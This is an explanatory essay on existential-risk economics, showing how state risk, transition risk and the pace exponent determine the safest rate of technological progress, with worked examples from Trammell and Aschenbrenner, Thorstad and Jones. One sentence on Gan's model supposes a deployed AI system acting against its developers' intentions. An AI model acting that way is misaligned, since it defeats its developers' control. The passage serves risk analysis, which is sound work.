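# How the Shape of the Hazard Function Sets the Safest Rate of Technological Progress

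## Hazard rates and the two kinds of technological risk

Technological progress has made most people far richer and healthier than their ancestors, but it has also produced nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. Economists and philosophers have begun to ask how the speed of progress affects the chance that civilisation survives it. The narrowest version of this question is how fast technology should advance if the only aim were to avoid a catastrophe.

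The safest pace of technological progress is greater than zero whenever existing technology carries some danger, because a civilisation that stops advancing has to live with that danger permanently. This does not show that faster is always safer. Whether the safest pace also has an upper limit depends on how the danger per year changes as people run experiments faster. If it rises sufficiently faster than the number of experiments per year, some finite pace is the safest. Otherwise, at least within the simple models that frame the question, there is no objection to speed on grounds of safety alone.

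Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give the main mathematical treatment in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, so a war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count. They also leave out natural disasters, citing an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from these is below one in 870,000.

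### Adding up risk over time

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Actuaries use the same quantity for a single life and call it the force of mortality. This condition of survival so far matters because civilisation can end only once, so next century's danger counts only in futures where civilisation survives until then.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, roughly the present-day figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Over 100 years, this adds up to a cumulative risk $X$ of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The probability of survival is $e^{-X} = e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 percent.

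Cumulative risk is the total hazard over a period. It is not a probability, although it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe when both are small. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of how regulators might pace AI development, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which produces a cumulative risk of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The difference grows at higher levels. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39, and values of 5 or 50 are also possible.

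At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation has about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. No constant rate above zero leaves any chance of surviving indefinitely. If the rate instead starts at 0.1 percent and falls by one hundredth of its value each year, the rates for all future years add up to only 0.1, and civilisation has a 90 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. The chance of surviving indefinitely is still zero if the rate falls too slowly, for example in proportion to one over the elapsed time, because the total then grows without limit.

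Because cumulative risk covers the whole future, it can fall even when the current hazard rate rises. Suppose one path has a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year for fifty years, another has 0.2 percent a year for ten years, and both are perfectly safe afterwards. The faster path has twice the hazard rate during its ten years, but its cumulative risk is 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the slower path. Someone who compared only this year's hazard rates would choose the slower path, which is riskier overall.

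### Technology level, pace and acceleration

Trammell and Aschenbrenner connect risk with progress by describing technology with a single index, the technology level $A$. Each level is a bundle of capabilities, which may include both a widespread ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to spot a new disease early, develop a vaccine or run a quarantine. A higher level can therefore be more or less dangerous than the one before. The pace, written $r$ here, is the speed at which $A$ rises, and so the rate at which people carry out the experiments that lead from one level to the next.

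An acceleration takes civilisation through the same levels of technology in the same order, only faster. This is a strong restriction, because governments can often support vaccine research while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to build. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that such steering may well do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research. But steering changes the path of technology, and the question here is how fast to move along a given path.

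Slowing down also differs from stopping. A civilisation that halves its pace still reaches every later technology level, but takes twice as long. One that stagnates, meaning it halts permanently at one level, never runs the experiments beyond that level and remains exposed to that level's dangers.

A hazard function gives the hazard rate for each technology level and pace. For choosing a pace, its shape means how the danger from experiments changes as people run more of them per year. If the number of experiments per year doubles, the danger per year doubles with a linear hazard, more than doubles with a convex hazard, and rises but less than doubles with a concave hazard. The hazard from experiments is proportional to $r^{\zeta}$, where the pace exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) determines which of the three cases applies.

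| Shape of the hazard | Example of the pace exponent | Hazard from experiments when the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 times as high |
| Convex | 2 | 4 times as high |
| Concave | 0.5 | about 1.4 times as high |

In the conference slides for *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe the convex case as one in which experiments are riskier when run concurrently than in sequence. The table shows only the danger per year. Doubling the pace also halves the number of years needed to complete a given set of experiments, so a higher hazard rate does not by itself mean more total risk.

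### State risk and transition risk

The pace exponent applies only to danger that comes from developing something new. State risk is danger that accrues with time spent at a given level of technology. For example, a crisis or a false alarm could set off a stockpile of nuclear weapons in any year the weapons exist, even if nobody is inventing anything. The hazard rate for state risk is $s(A)$, which depends on the technology level but not on the pace.

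Transition risk is the danger of developing new technology. Some authors, including Gan, call it step risk or step hazard. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a frontier virology lab, where the danger comes from running experiments whose results nobody yet knows. The lab can avoid this danger by not running the experiments.

Many technologies carry both. In Gan's model of AI development, a deployed AI system poses a state hazard for every month it is in use, since it has that many more chances to act against its developers' intentions, while training a stronger system poses a step hazard. The simplest hazard function with room for both adds them:

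$$\text{hazard rate} = s(A) + k(A)\,r^{\zeta}$$

The term $k(A)$ measures how dangerous experiments are at technology level $A$. Some stretches of the path may be much worse than others.

Definitions of transition risk often assume a particular shape for it. In Gan's model, the step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how fast. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopaedia-style entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, likewise describes the total risk of a transition as generally independent of how long the transition takes. Both effectively set the pace exponent at 1. This is a reasonable starting point, but it fixes by definition the exponent that determines whether a finite safest pace exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave the exponent open.

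The same entry links state risk with nature and transition risk with human activity. Its example of a state risk is an asteroid impact, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year for it to happen. The entry starts from the view that most existential risk is man-made and concludes that most of it comes from transitions. This inference is shaky because nuclear arsenals are man-made, yet the danger they pose today is a state risk.

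The idea that faster progress can shorten exposure to risk predates these terms. Beckstead (2013), in the philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, observed that if humanity can have a long future, it must be able to reach a condition in which the risk of destruction is extremely small, perhaps through better surveillance technology or better political institutions. Faster development would bring that condition sooner. Beckstead illustrated this with a hypothetical century with a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that a major nuclear war causes extinction. Getting through this period in 99 years instead of 100 reduces the chance of war by a hundredth of its value, and so reduces the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. If the expected future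 is ten billion years long, that reduction is worth 100 expected years of civilisation. Beckstead called the calculation speculative and acknowledged that someone else might produce one that supports the opposite conclusion.

The explicit distinction appears to come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though there were some earlier mentions, according to the EA Forum entry. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks of life before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. Yet Trammell and Aschenbrenner credit the same book with an informal version of their opening argument, that slowing down for the sake of long-term survival is a mistake when danger depends only on the level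 of technology. The two positions are compatible, because which one applies depends on how large each risk is and on how the pace of progress affects the danger of the transition.

### How the question took its present form

Aschenbrenner began the work as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, supervised by Trammell. In the first public draft, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), the hazard rate rose with the economy's total output of consumption goods and fell with total spending on safety. The formula had no term for the rate of discovery. It used totals rather than amounts per person because the danger of climate change, for instance, depends on all emissions together. Faster growth raised the hazard rate at first but improved the odds of long-run survival, since richer people would choose to spend more on safety.

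That omission drew an objection almost immediately. When Aschenbrenner presented the draft on the EA Forum under the title *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter brought up Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. Faster growth would then mean drawing the same balls sooner, without changing the total risk. The commenter gave two extreme cases. If growth halted for 1,000 years, the hazard rate in the model, as the commenter read it, would stay fixed and risk would keep accumulating. Intuitively, the rate should drop close to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. If the economy instead reached the end of growth instantly, the model would imply almost no chance of extinction, even though humanity would have made every dangerous discovery at once.

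The thread also contains a comparison with the old puzzle of whether to walk or run through the rain over a fixed distance. In falling rain, running helps, because less time outdoors means fewer drops on the head. Now imagine the raindrops hanging motionless in the air. A runner sweeps through exactly as many of them as a walker does, and speed makes no difference. Falling rain behaves like state risk, and the hanging drops behave like transition risk with a linear hazard. (Nothing in the picture corresponds to a convex hazard, for which the drops would have to multiply as the runner sped up.)

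Another participant defended the draft by arguing that ideas are harmless until people act on them. On this view, the danger in synthetic biology might come from many laboratories producing exotic organisms, not from understanding the field. The participant granted that risk could depend partly on the rate of change, but asked whether present technology was really so safe. The commenter answered with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19 percent chance of man-made existential catastrophe within a century. Excluding the risk from future AI and unforeseen dangers, and some of the risk from engineered pandemics, left between 0.3 and 4 percent. Even 1 percent per century makes catastrophe almost certain over enough centuries, and the commenter withdrew the phrase "near zero" but still held that a halt would lower the hazard rate.

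A reply months later conceded the main point, that the hazard rate at any moment also depends on "experiments that might go wrong" at that moment. The model had left this out for simplicity. The reply added, as a correction, that Ord's figure is no guide to today's hazard rate, because the figure covers a whole century and much of it reflects inventions that Ord expects later in that century. The reply also included a guess that most of today's hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate.

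The next version, *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020), kept the original framing, in which risk first rises and then falls as the economy grows. A three-part forum series, which Ben Snodin co-wrote with input from Trammell, summarised the paper, criticised it and, in *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, suggested extensions. By 2024 Trammell had become a co-author and the model was quite different. The abstract of the working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) listed the shorter time spent at each technology level as the first reason acceleration typically lowers risk, ahead of the growing willingness to pay for safety.

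The full text of December 2024 included a section on transition risk, including the pace exponent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that acceleration could raise or lower this kind of risk, and they described their model of it as "in no sense a thorough study". They also treated the two risks largely as separate cases. In their transition-risk formula, the hazard fell to zero when progress stopped, so a complete halt was always the safest path. That result holds only if nothing that already exists is dangerous.

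A year later, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) weighed the two risks against each other in the December revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*. Their headline result was the risk-minimising growth rate, which they described as typically positive and possibly high. In a passage reproduced in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that a strictly convex hazard can make this rate finite, but that even a little state risk keeps it above zero. Below that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so society faces no trade-off between them.

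## How pace affects each kind of risk on its own

Pace affects state risk and transition risk differently. Suppose first that new experiments are harmless and all danger comes from existing technology. The hazard rate is then just $s(A)$.

### State risk, level by level

As an integral over time, cumulative risk is

$$X = \int_0^\infty s(A_t)\,dt$$

Here $A_t$ is the technology level at time $t$. The pace of progress determines $A_t$ at each date but does not appear explicitly in this formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show the pace explicitly by adding up the same risk by technology level instead of by year.

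Consider a short stretch of the technology path, of length $dA$. At pace $r$, civilisation takes $dA/r$ years to cross it. The hazard rate during those years is $s(A)$, so the crossing adds $s(A)\,dA/r$ to cumulative risk. Adding up all the stretches from today's level $A_0$ onwards gives

$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{s(A)}{r(A)}\,dA$$

where $r(A)$ is the pace at which civilisation passes through level $A$. The two formulas give the same total as long as technology never goes backwards and eventually passes every level, because each level then counts exactly once.

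Suppose ten successive levels each carry a hazard of 0.2 percent a year. A civilisation that advances one level a year spends ten years among them and accumulates a risk of 0.02. At two levels a year, it accumulates only 0.01 because it spends five years there instead of ten, although each level is just as dangerous.

Raising the pace at any level lowers the fraction $s(A)/r(A)$ at that level and leaves it unchanged at other levels. So if $X$ is finite, any acceleration lowers it, however brief and wherever on the path it happens. Doubling the pace everywhere halves $X$, which replaces the probability of survival with its square root, so a 49 percent chance of survival would become 70 percent.

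The gain from a brief acceleration equals the time saved multiplied by the hazard rate at the time. A civilisation that doubles its pace for one year covers two years' worth of technology, and so avoids one year of the current hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a sudden leap to the technology of ten years from now, when today's hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year and rising by 2 percent a year. The leap lowers $X$ by about 0.011 and raises the probability of survival from about 65 percent to a little under 66 percent.

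This applies only to progress that lasts. If technology jumps to a higher level for a few years and then drops back to its old path, civilisation spends those years at the higher level instead of the lower one. Cumulative risk rises if the higher level is more dangerous and falls if it is safer.

### Why the safer path can look more dangerous

The ten-year leap would immediately raise the hazard rate from 0.1 to about 0.12 percent a year, even though it would also raise the chance of long-run survival. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe this as a possible "illusion of risky growth".

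The illusion can last a long time. Suppose civilisation has to pass through fifty levels with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, then fifty with a hazard of 0.3 percent a year, and is safe after that. At one level a year, $X$ is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. At two levels a year, it is 0.10, and the probability of survival rises from 82 to 90 percent. But in year 30 the faster civilisation is among the more dangerous levels, and its hazard rate is three times that of the slower one. Its accumulated risk is also higher from year 25 until about year 67, when the slower civilisation, still passing through the dangerous levels, overtakes it.

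Someone who cares mainly about the next fifty years therefore has a reason to prefer the slower path in this example. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. The usual view is the reverse, that people who worry about the distant future are the ones who want to slow down.

### When cumulative risk is infinite

So far cumulative risk $X$ has been finite, but it is infinite if the hazard rate never falls below 0.01 percent a year, however far technology advances. It stays infinite when a temporary acceleration subtracts a finite amount from it, so the probability of surviving indefinitely is zero with or without the acceleration.

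A permanent acceleration can do more, provided the hazard rate falls towards zero as technology advances. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today and is inversely proportional to the technology level $A$. If $A$ rises by the same amount every year, the hazard rate eventually falls in proportion to one over the elapsed time. That is too slow to keep $X$ finite, so catastrophe is certain. Doubling the yearly increase would not help, because half of an infinite total is still infinite. But if $A$ grows by 2 percent a year, the hazard rate falls by about 2 percent a year and $X$ is only 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, which gives a 95 percent chance of survival, even though civilisation passes through the same technologies on both paths.

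At the opposite extreme, a civilisation that stagnates permanently at level $A$ faces the hazard rate $s(A)$ forever, so catastrophe is certain even if that level is relatively safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to live again through the following century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biotechnological hazards. If such resets kept happening, a catastrophe would presumably occur eventually.

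A temporary pause is much less serious than stagnation. Pausing for ten years at a level of technology with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds 0.01 to cumulative risk, and then progress resumes.

A catastrophe that is certain to happen may still be very far away, which limits what we can conclude from an infinite total hazard. A civilisation with a constant hazard of 0.01 percent a year can expect to last 10,000 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it can expect to last 1,000. If further progress permanently raises the hazard from the lower rate to the higher one, accelerating doesn't change the probability of surviving forever, which is zero either way, but it does bring the likely end closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in a version of their model where catastrophe is certain.

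A comment under the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the related worry that if risk is low now and much higher later, carrying on means "climbing the risk mountain" before reaching safety on the other side. At least when all the risk is state risk, a higher peak is a reason to cross faster, because each year spent near it is more dangerous. The worry is a stronger argument for not climbing at all. Suppose that even the fastest feasible crossing carries a cumulative risk of 3, which leaves a 5 percent chance of reaching the far side. A civilisation that stayed at the foot of the mountain, with a hazard of 0.01 percent a year, could expect to last 10,000 years. Cumulative risk favours the crossing, because it is finite there and infinite at the foot, but someone could prefer the 10,000 years without making a mathematical error.

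### Thorstad's objection

Whether $X$ is finite depends on whether more advanced technology will eventually be safer, and the calculation so far gives no reason to expect that it will. This is the main objection to drawing optimistic conclusions from the calculation. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* and the later article *High risk, low reward*, criticised the time of perils hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, existential risk is high now and will stay high for perhaps several centuries, but will drop to a low level if humanity survives that long. Thorstad was writing about the value of efforts to reduce existential risk, but the objection applies equally to arguments for faster progress.

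People who think risk is high today usually point to new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will be far more powerful. So, as Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*, the same reasoning suggests that risk will go up, and anyone who expects it to fall needs a separate argument that humanity will soon learn to manage its inventions.

One such argument is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that the benefit of uniting is limited. A nation with a twentieth of the world's people already has a twentieth of the world's stake in survival, so safety would matter at most twenty times as much to a world government as it does to that nation's government. Thorstad thinks the necessary reduction in risk is orders of magnitude larger than that.

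More advanced safety technology does not always make the world safer. Full protection from asteroids would require a means of deflecting large ones, but leading writers on existential risk advise against developing it, because military or mining uses would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

Thorstad also shows that it matters how soon and how far risk falls. In the model, humanity faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe in each perilous century and a much lower risk per century afterwards. The chance of surviving ten perilous centuries is about 11 percent. Doubling the pace would shorten the period to five centuries and raise the chance to 33 percent. The benefit depends on how safe the later period is. With two perilous centuries followed by a permanent risk of 1 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive for about 65 more centuries. Getting through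 the peril in one century instead of two raises this to 80. Catastrophe is still certain eventually, because the 1 percent risk never goes away.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, but they argue that acceleration still cannot lower the chance of long-term survival and may raise it. If the hazard does not eventually fall towards zero, no pace can secure long-term survival, so acceleration cannot make it less likely. If the hazard falls quickly enough, acceleration makes survival more likely.

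This is a good reply for someone who cares only about the probability of surviving indefinitely. It is less convincing for someone who also values the centuries before a catastrophe, since faster progress towards a permanently more dangerous world leaves fewer of them. It also holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, which excludes safeguards that improve only as time passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not find it very satisfying either, since it means accelerating progress on "the blind hope" that risk will eventually start to fall.

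Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for a better reason in economics, arguing that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad criticised the version of this argument in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, partly because consumption drove the risk there, whereas the dangers that worry most people in the field, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come mainly from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids the criticism because its hazard depends directly on technology. Whether it does depends on how well societies choose their safety policies.

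### Transition risk and the three cases

Now suppose that everything that already exists is safe, and the only danger comes from experiments. The hazard rate is $k(A)\,r^{\zeta}$, which is zero when nobody is experimenting. The change from time to technology works as before. Crossing a stretch of length $dA$ takes $dA/r$ years, so it adds

$$k(A)\,r^{\zeta} \times \frac{dA}{r} = k(A)\,r^{\zeta-1}\,dA$$

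to cumulative risk. For the whole path,

$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} k(A)\,r(A)^{\zeta-1}\,dA$$

The exponent drops from $\zeta$ to $\zeta - 1$ because a faster pace also shortens the time civilisation spends on each stretch of progress. Doubling the pace multiplies the hazard rate by $2^{\zeta}$ and halves the time, so it multiplies the risk per unit of progress by $2^{\zeta-1}$.

If the hazard is linear ($\zeta = 1$), the higher hazard rate and the shorter time cancel, so pace has no effect on cumulative risk. If it is convex ($\zeta$ above 1), the hazard rate rises by a larger factor than the time falls, so going faster is more dangerous. If it is concave ($\zeta$ below 1), the time falls by a larger factor than the hazard rate rises, so going faster is safer. At $\zeta = 0$, the hazard does not depend on pace, and the formula is the same as for state risk.

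Suppose ten experiments remain, and each carries a risk of about 1 percent when people run one a year. At that pace, they take ten years and the cumulative risk is 0.10. Running two a year takes five years. With a linear hazard, the hazard rate is then 2 percent a year, and the cumulative risk is again 0.10. With $\zeta = 2$, the rate is 4 percent a year and the cumulative risk is 0.20. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the rate is about 1.4 percent a year and the cumulative risk is 0.07. The table also shows a slower pace and the case where the experiments are harmless but existing technology carries a risk of 1 percent a year.

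| Source of the danger | One experiment every two years | One a year | Two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, convex ($\zeta = 2$) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Experiments, linear ($\zeta = 1$) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Experiments, concave ($\zeta = 0.5$) | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Existing technology, 1 percent a year | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

At one experiment a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent in every row. Doubling the pace raises it to 18 percent if $\zeta$ is 2 and lowers it to about 7 percent if $\zeta$ is 0.5.

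The hazard rate rises with the pace in all three rows for experiments, so evidence that years with more research are more dangerous is not enough to show that research should slow down.

The differences become very large at extreme paces. If people ran all ten experiments in a single year, the cumulative risk would be 1 with $\zeta = 2$, which leaves a 37 percent chance of survival. With $\zeta = 0.5$ it would be about 0.03. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in the concave case, sufficiently rapid progress comes arbitrarily close to a risk-free jump. This seems implausible for real laboratories. A single exponent may reasonably describe what happens when the pace doubles or halves, but probably not what happens when a century of research takes place in a week.

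### The urn and Russian roulette

Bostrom's urn, a well-known picture of dangerous research, belongs to the linear case. Each ball drawn from the urn is a discovery. Humanity has so far drawn mostly white (beneficial) balls and some grey ones, but no black ball that would destroy it. A ball's colour does not depend on when someone draws it or on how many other people are drawing at the same time. If one ball in a thousand is black in a very large urn, the chance of surviving 1,000 draws is about 37 percent, whether they take ten years or ten thousand.

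A comment under *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum post about the paper in which the urn appears, proposes that each draw changes the colours of the remaining balls. For instance, a better way of making vaccines might turn an engineered virus from a black ball into a grey one. In the formula, earlier discoveries lower $k(A)$ at later levels. If $k(A)$ falls fast enough, cumulative risk is finite even though the drawing never stops. This avoids the urn's apparent implication that a civilisation that keeps inventing things will eventually destroy itself. The order of the draws then matters a great deal, but their speed still does not, because the exponent is still 1.

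The economist Charles Jones used a similar idea in the "Russian roulette" model of economic growth in *Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, a draft of an article published in 2016). In the model, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually produces an idea that raises consumption by a fixed percentage, but with a small probability $\pi$ it causes a disaster that kills the generation. A generation that does no research keeps its existing consumption and runs no risk. Another generation is born after a disaster, so the disaster is not an existential catastrophe in this version, but the same hazard can describe the end of civilisation.

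Jones wanted to know whether a rich enough society should stop research, which is a question about welfare as well as safety. In the model, each generation plays one round or none, so Jones never had to decide whether playing two rounds at once would be more dangerous than playing them in turn. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner put it, the model implicitly adopts an exponent of 1, and so does Jones's 2024 model of AI risk. The result that pace is neutral therefore comes from how Jones set up the problem and is not evidence about how research behaves.

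It is easy to overlook that pace has no effect on total risk when the hazard is proportional to the growth rate. An earlier draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) compares an economy to a car that people can drive "slowly and safely, or fast and recklessly", which suggests that speed makes each kilometre more dangerous. But the draft then assumes, for simplicity, that mortality is proportional to the growth rate. If growth of 20 percent in one generation adds 0.02 to mortality, growth of 10 percent in each of two generations adds 0.01 both times, for the same total. In the same way, doubling the car's speed would double the chance of a crash in any given minute but would not change the chance of a crash over the whole trip.

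### Changing the technology index

Trammell and Aschenbrenner express the Russian roulette model in their own terms by writing the hazard rate as $\pi\,r/A$, which makes it proportional to the percentage growth rate of technology. Going from level $A_0$ to level $A_1$ then produces a cumulative risk of $\pi \ln(A_1/A_0)$, regardless of pace. If $\pi$ is 0.01, every doubling of technology adds about 0.007 to cumulative risk, whether it takes ten years or a hundred.

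Here $k(A)$ is $\pi/A$, so each additional unit of technology is less dangerous than the one before, but every doubling is equally dangerous because a doubling from a higher level contains more units. The technology index has no natural unit. It could count single inventions, percentage increases or anything else that rises as technology advances. If the effect of pace depended on the choice of unit, the distinction between convex and concave hazards would be of little use.

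Changing the unit used to count experiments changes the hazard rate's coefficient but not its exponent. Suppose that people count experiments in pairs, so a pace of two experiments a year becomes one pair a year. If the hazard rate was $0.01\,r^2$ with $r$ in experiments a year, it is $0.01 \times (2p)^2 = 0.04\,p^2$ with $p$ in pairs a year.

The same is true if the new unit varies along the path. Let $B = f(A)$ be any smooth new index that always rises when $A$ does. The pace on the new index is $r_B = f'(A)\,r$, where $f'(A)$ is the number of new units per old unit at that level. Substituting this into the hazard rate gives

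$$k(A)\,r^{\zeta} = \frac{k(A)}{f'(A)^{\zeta}}\;r_B^{\zeta}$$

The fraction depends only on the technology level, so it is the $k$ of the new index. The exponent stays at $\zeta$ because doubling the pace at a given level halves the time spent there, whichever index is used.

The choice of index does affect how people should describe the past. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, anyone who thinks the hazard from research has risen must believe that each 1% increase in technology has become more dangerous. But the hazard could have risen without individual inventions becoming more dangerous, because there are more of them each year.

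Measuring the pace by research effort can change the exponent. In Jones's richer model, the number of new ideas per year is proportional to the number of scientists raised to a power $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the danger per year is proportional to the number of new ideas. Quadrupling the number of scientists would then double both the speed of technological progress and the danger per year, so cumulative risk would stay the same. Hiring more scientists would not make the whole path safer, even though the hazard is concave in the number of scientists.

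### Stopping and slowing down

When experiments are the only source of danger, a civilisation can avoid all future risk by never running another one. Yet slowing down leaves the risk unchanged in the linear case and increases it in the concave case. This may seem odd, since stopping looks like the most extreme way of slowing down.

Stopping removes the later experiments from the integral for $X$, while slowing down only postpones them. In the ten-experiment example, stopping after the fourth experiment leaves a cumulative risk of 0.04. With a linear hazard, halving the pace leaves the cumulative risk at 0.10 and moves the last experiment from year 10 to year 20.

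With a concave hazard, slowing down increases the cumulative risk until progress stops completely, when the risk drops to zero. At one experiment per century and $\zeta = 0.5$, the hazard rate is only 0.1 percent a year, but it lasts for 1,000 years and adds up to 1. With a convex hazard, the cumulative risk falls towards zero as progress slows. At the same pace and $\zeta = 2$, all ten experiments together carry a cumulative risk of only 0.001. A sufficiently slow civilisation could be nearly as safe as one that stopped, and still make every discovery eventually.

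Pausing and then resuming at the old pace does not have this benefit, even if the hazard is convex. Suppose researchers run five experiments, wait for ten years, and run the other five at one a year as before. They have run every experiment at the same pace as they would have without the pause, so the cumulative risk is still 0.10. Spreading the experiments out would have lowered it. If researchers hurry to make up for lost time afterwards, the pause raises the risk. (It could still lower the risk if people used the ten years to make the remaining experiments safer, but that is a benefit of better safeguards and does not depend on convexity.)

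All of this assumes that stopping is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say a growing literature on technology and existential risk makes the same assumption. But even a small state risk eventually outweighs the advantage of stopping. Stopping after the fourth of ten experiments avoids a transition risk of 0.06. If the technology at that point carries a hazard of 0.05 percent a year, the stationary civilisation accumulates the same amount of state risk in 120 years, and the risk keeps accumulating indefinitely.

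The danger of stopping forever is no reason to think that a civilisation moving at half today's pace is worse off than one moving at today's pace. If the hazard from experiments is convex, the slower civilisation has more state risk and less transition risk, and which is safer depends on how large the two risks are. The newsletter 2PM goes much further than the danger of stopping justifies when it claims that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions" and that risk has to be "outrun".

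## The pace that minimises total risk

A civilisation with nuclear weapons and virology laboratories faces both state risk and transition risk. If the hazard from experiments is convex, going faster reduces state risk but adds transition risk. At the safest pace, going slightly faster would reduce state risk by exactly as much as it would add transition risk.

In the 2PM passage, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that state risk keeps this pace above zero and that strict convexity "can" make it finite. Both statements follow from the hazard function $s(A) + k(A)\,r^{\zeta}$, as does a formula for the pace.

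There is a trade-off between the two hazards because this function adds them. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead multiplied a term for the technology level by a term for the pace, which makes the hazard zero when the pace is zero, so there is no trade-off.

### Adding the two risks

Adding the separate totals for state risk and transition risk gives

$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \left[\frac{s(A)}{r(A)} + k(A)\,r(A)^{\zeta-1}\right] dA$$

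The expression in brackets is the risk per unit of progress. At each level, it depends only on the pace at that level, so the path with the lowest total risk uses the safest pace at every level. This assumes that civilisation can change its pace freely from one level to the next, and that rushing through today's levels doesn't make later ones more dangerous. The second assumption fails if safeguards need time to mature, which can be a reason to slow down even when the hazard is linear.

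Suppose existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and experiments add 0.05 percent a year at the present pace. If the present pace is 1, one unit of progress is the amount civilisation now makes in a year. The table shows the risk per unit of progress, in percent.

| Pace exponent | Half the present pace | Present pace | Twice the present pace | Four times the present pace | Safest pace |
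|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | no upper limit |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | about 15 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 1 |

To find the last column, differentiate the risk per unit of progress with respect to the pace and set the result to zero:

$$-\frac{s}{r^2} + (\zeta-1)\,k\,r^{\zeta-2} = 0$$

Multiplying by $r^2$ and rearranging gives the safest pace, $r^*$:

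$$r^* = \left(\frac{s}{(\zeta-1)\,k}\right)^{1/\zeta}$$

This holds for $\zeta$ above 1. The derivative is then negative below $r^*$ and positive above it, so $r^*$ minimises the risk. If $\zeta$ is 1 or less, the second term of the derivative is zero or negative, so every increase in pace lowers the risk and no finite pace is the safest.

In the example, $s/k$ is 0.1/0.05 = 2. An exponent of 1.1 gives $20^{1/1.1}$, or about 15. An exponent of 2 gives the square root of 2, and an exponent of 3 gives exactly 1. So the same civilisation, with the same hazard rate today, should go about 15 times as fast, 41 percent faster or no faster, depending on the exponent, which nobody can infer from today's hazard rate.

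How much a wrong pace adds to the risk also depends on the exponent. If $\zeta$ is 2, going at either twice or half the safest pace raises the risk per unit of progress by 25 percent. If $\zeta$ is 3, going twice as fast raises it by 67 percent and going half as fast by 42 percent, so someone unsure of the safest pace has some reason to err on the slow side. For exponents below 2, it is better to err on the fast side.

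The figure of 15 is speculative because it assumes that the same power function holds from the present pace up to one fifteen times as high, and nobody has experience of progress that fast. With an exponent of 1.1, going fifteen times as fast would cut the risk per unit of progress from 0.15 to 0.07 percent, but doubling the pace would achieve more than half of that reduction.

### Why the safest pace is above zero

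The formula gives a positive pace whenever $s$ is positive, but the result doesn't depend on power functions. Let $s$ be today's state hazard and $T$ today's transition hazard. At the present pace, the risk per unit of progress is $s + T$. If civilisation slows to a fraction $m$ of that pace, each unit takes $1/m$ years, and state risk alone adds $s/m$. This grows without limit as $m$ approaches zero, so a sufficiently slow pace is more dangerous than the present one, however safe the experiments have become. The argument assumes nothing about the transition hazard except that it cannot be negative.

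The same argument shows how far a slowdown could possibly help. Slowing to a fraction $m$ must raise total risk if $s/m$ is greater than $s + T$, which happens when

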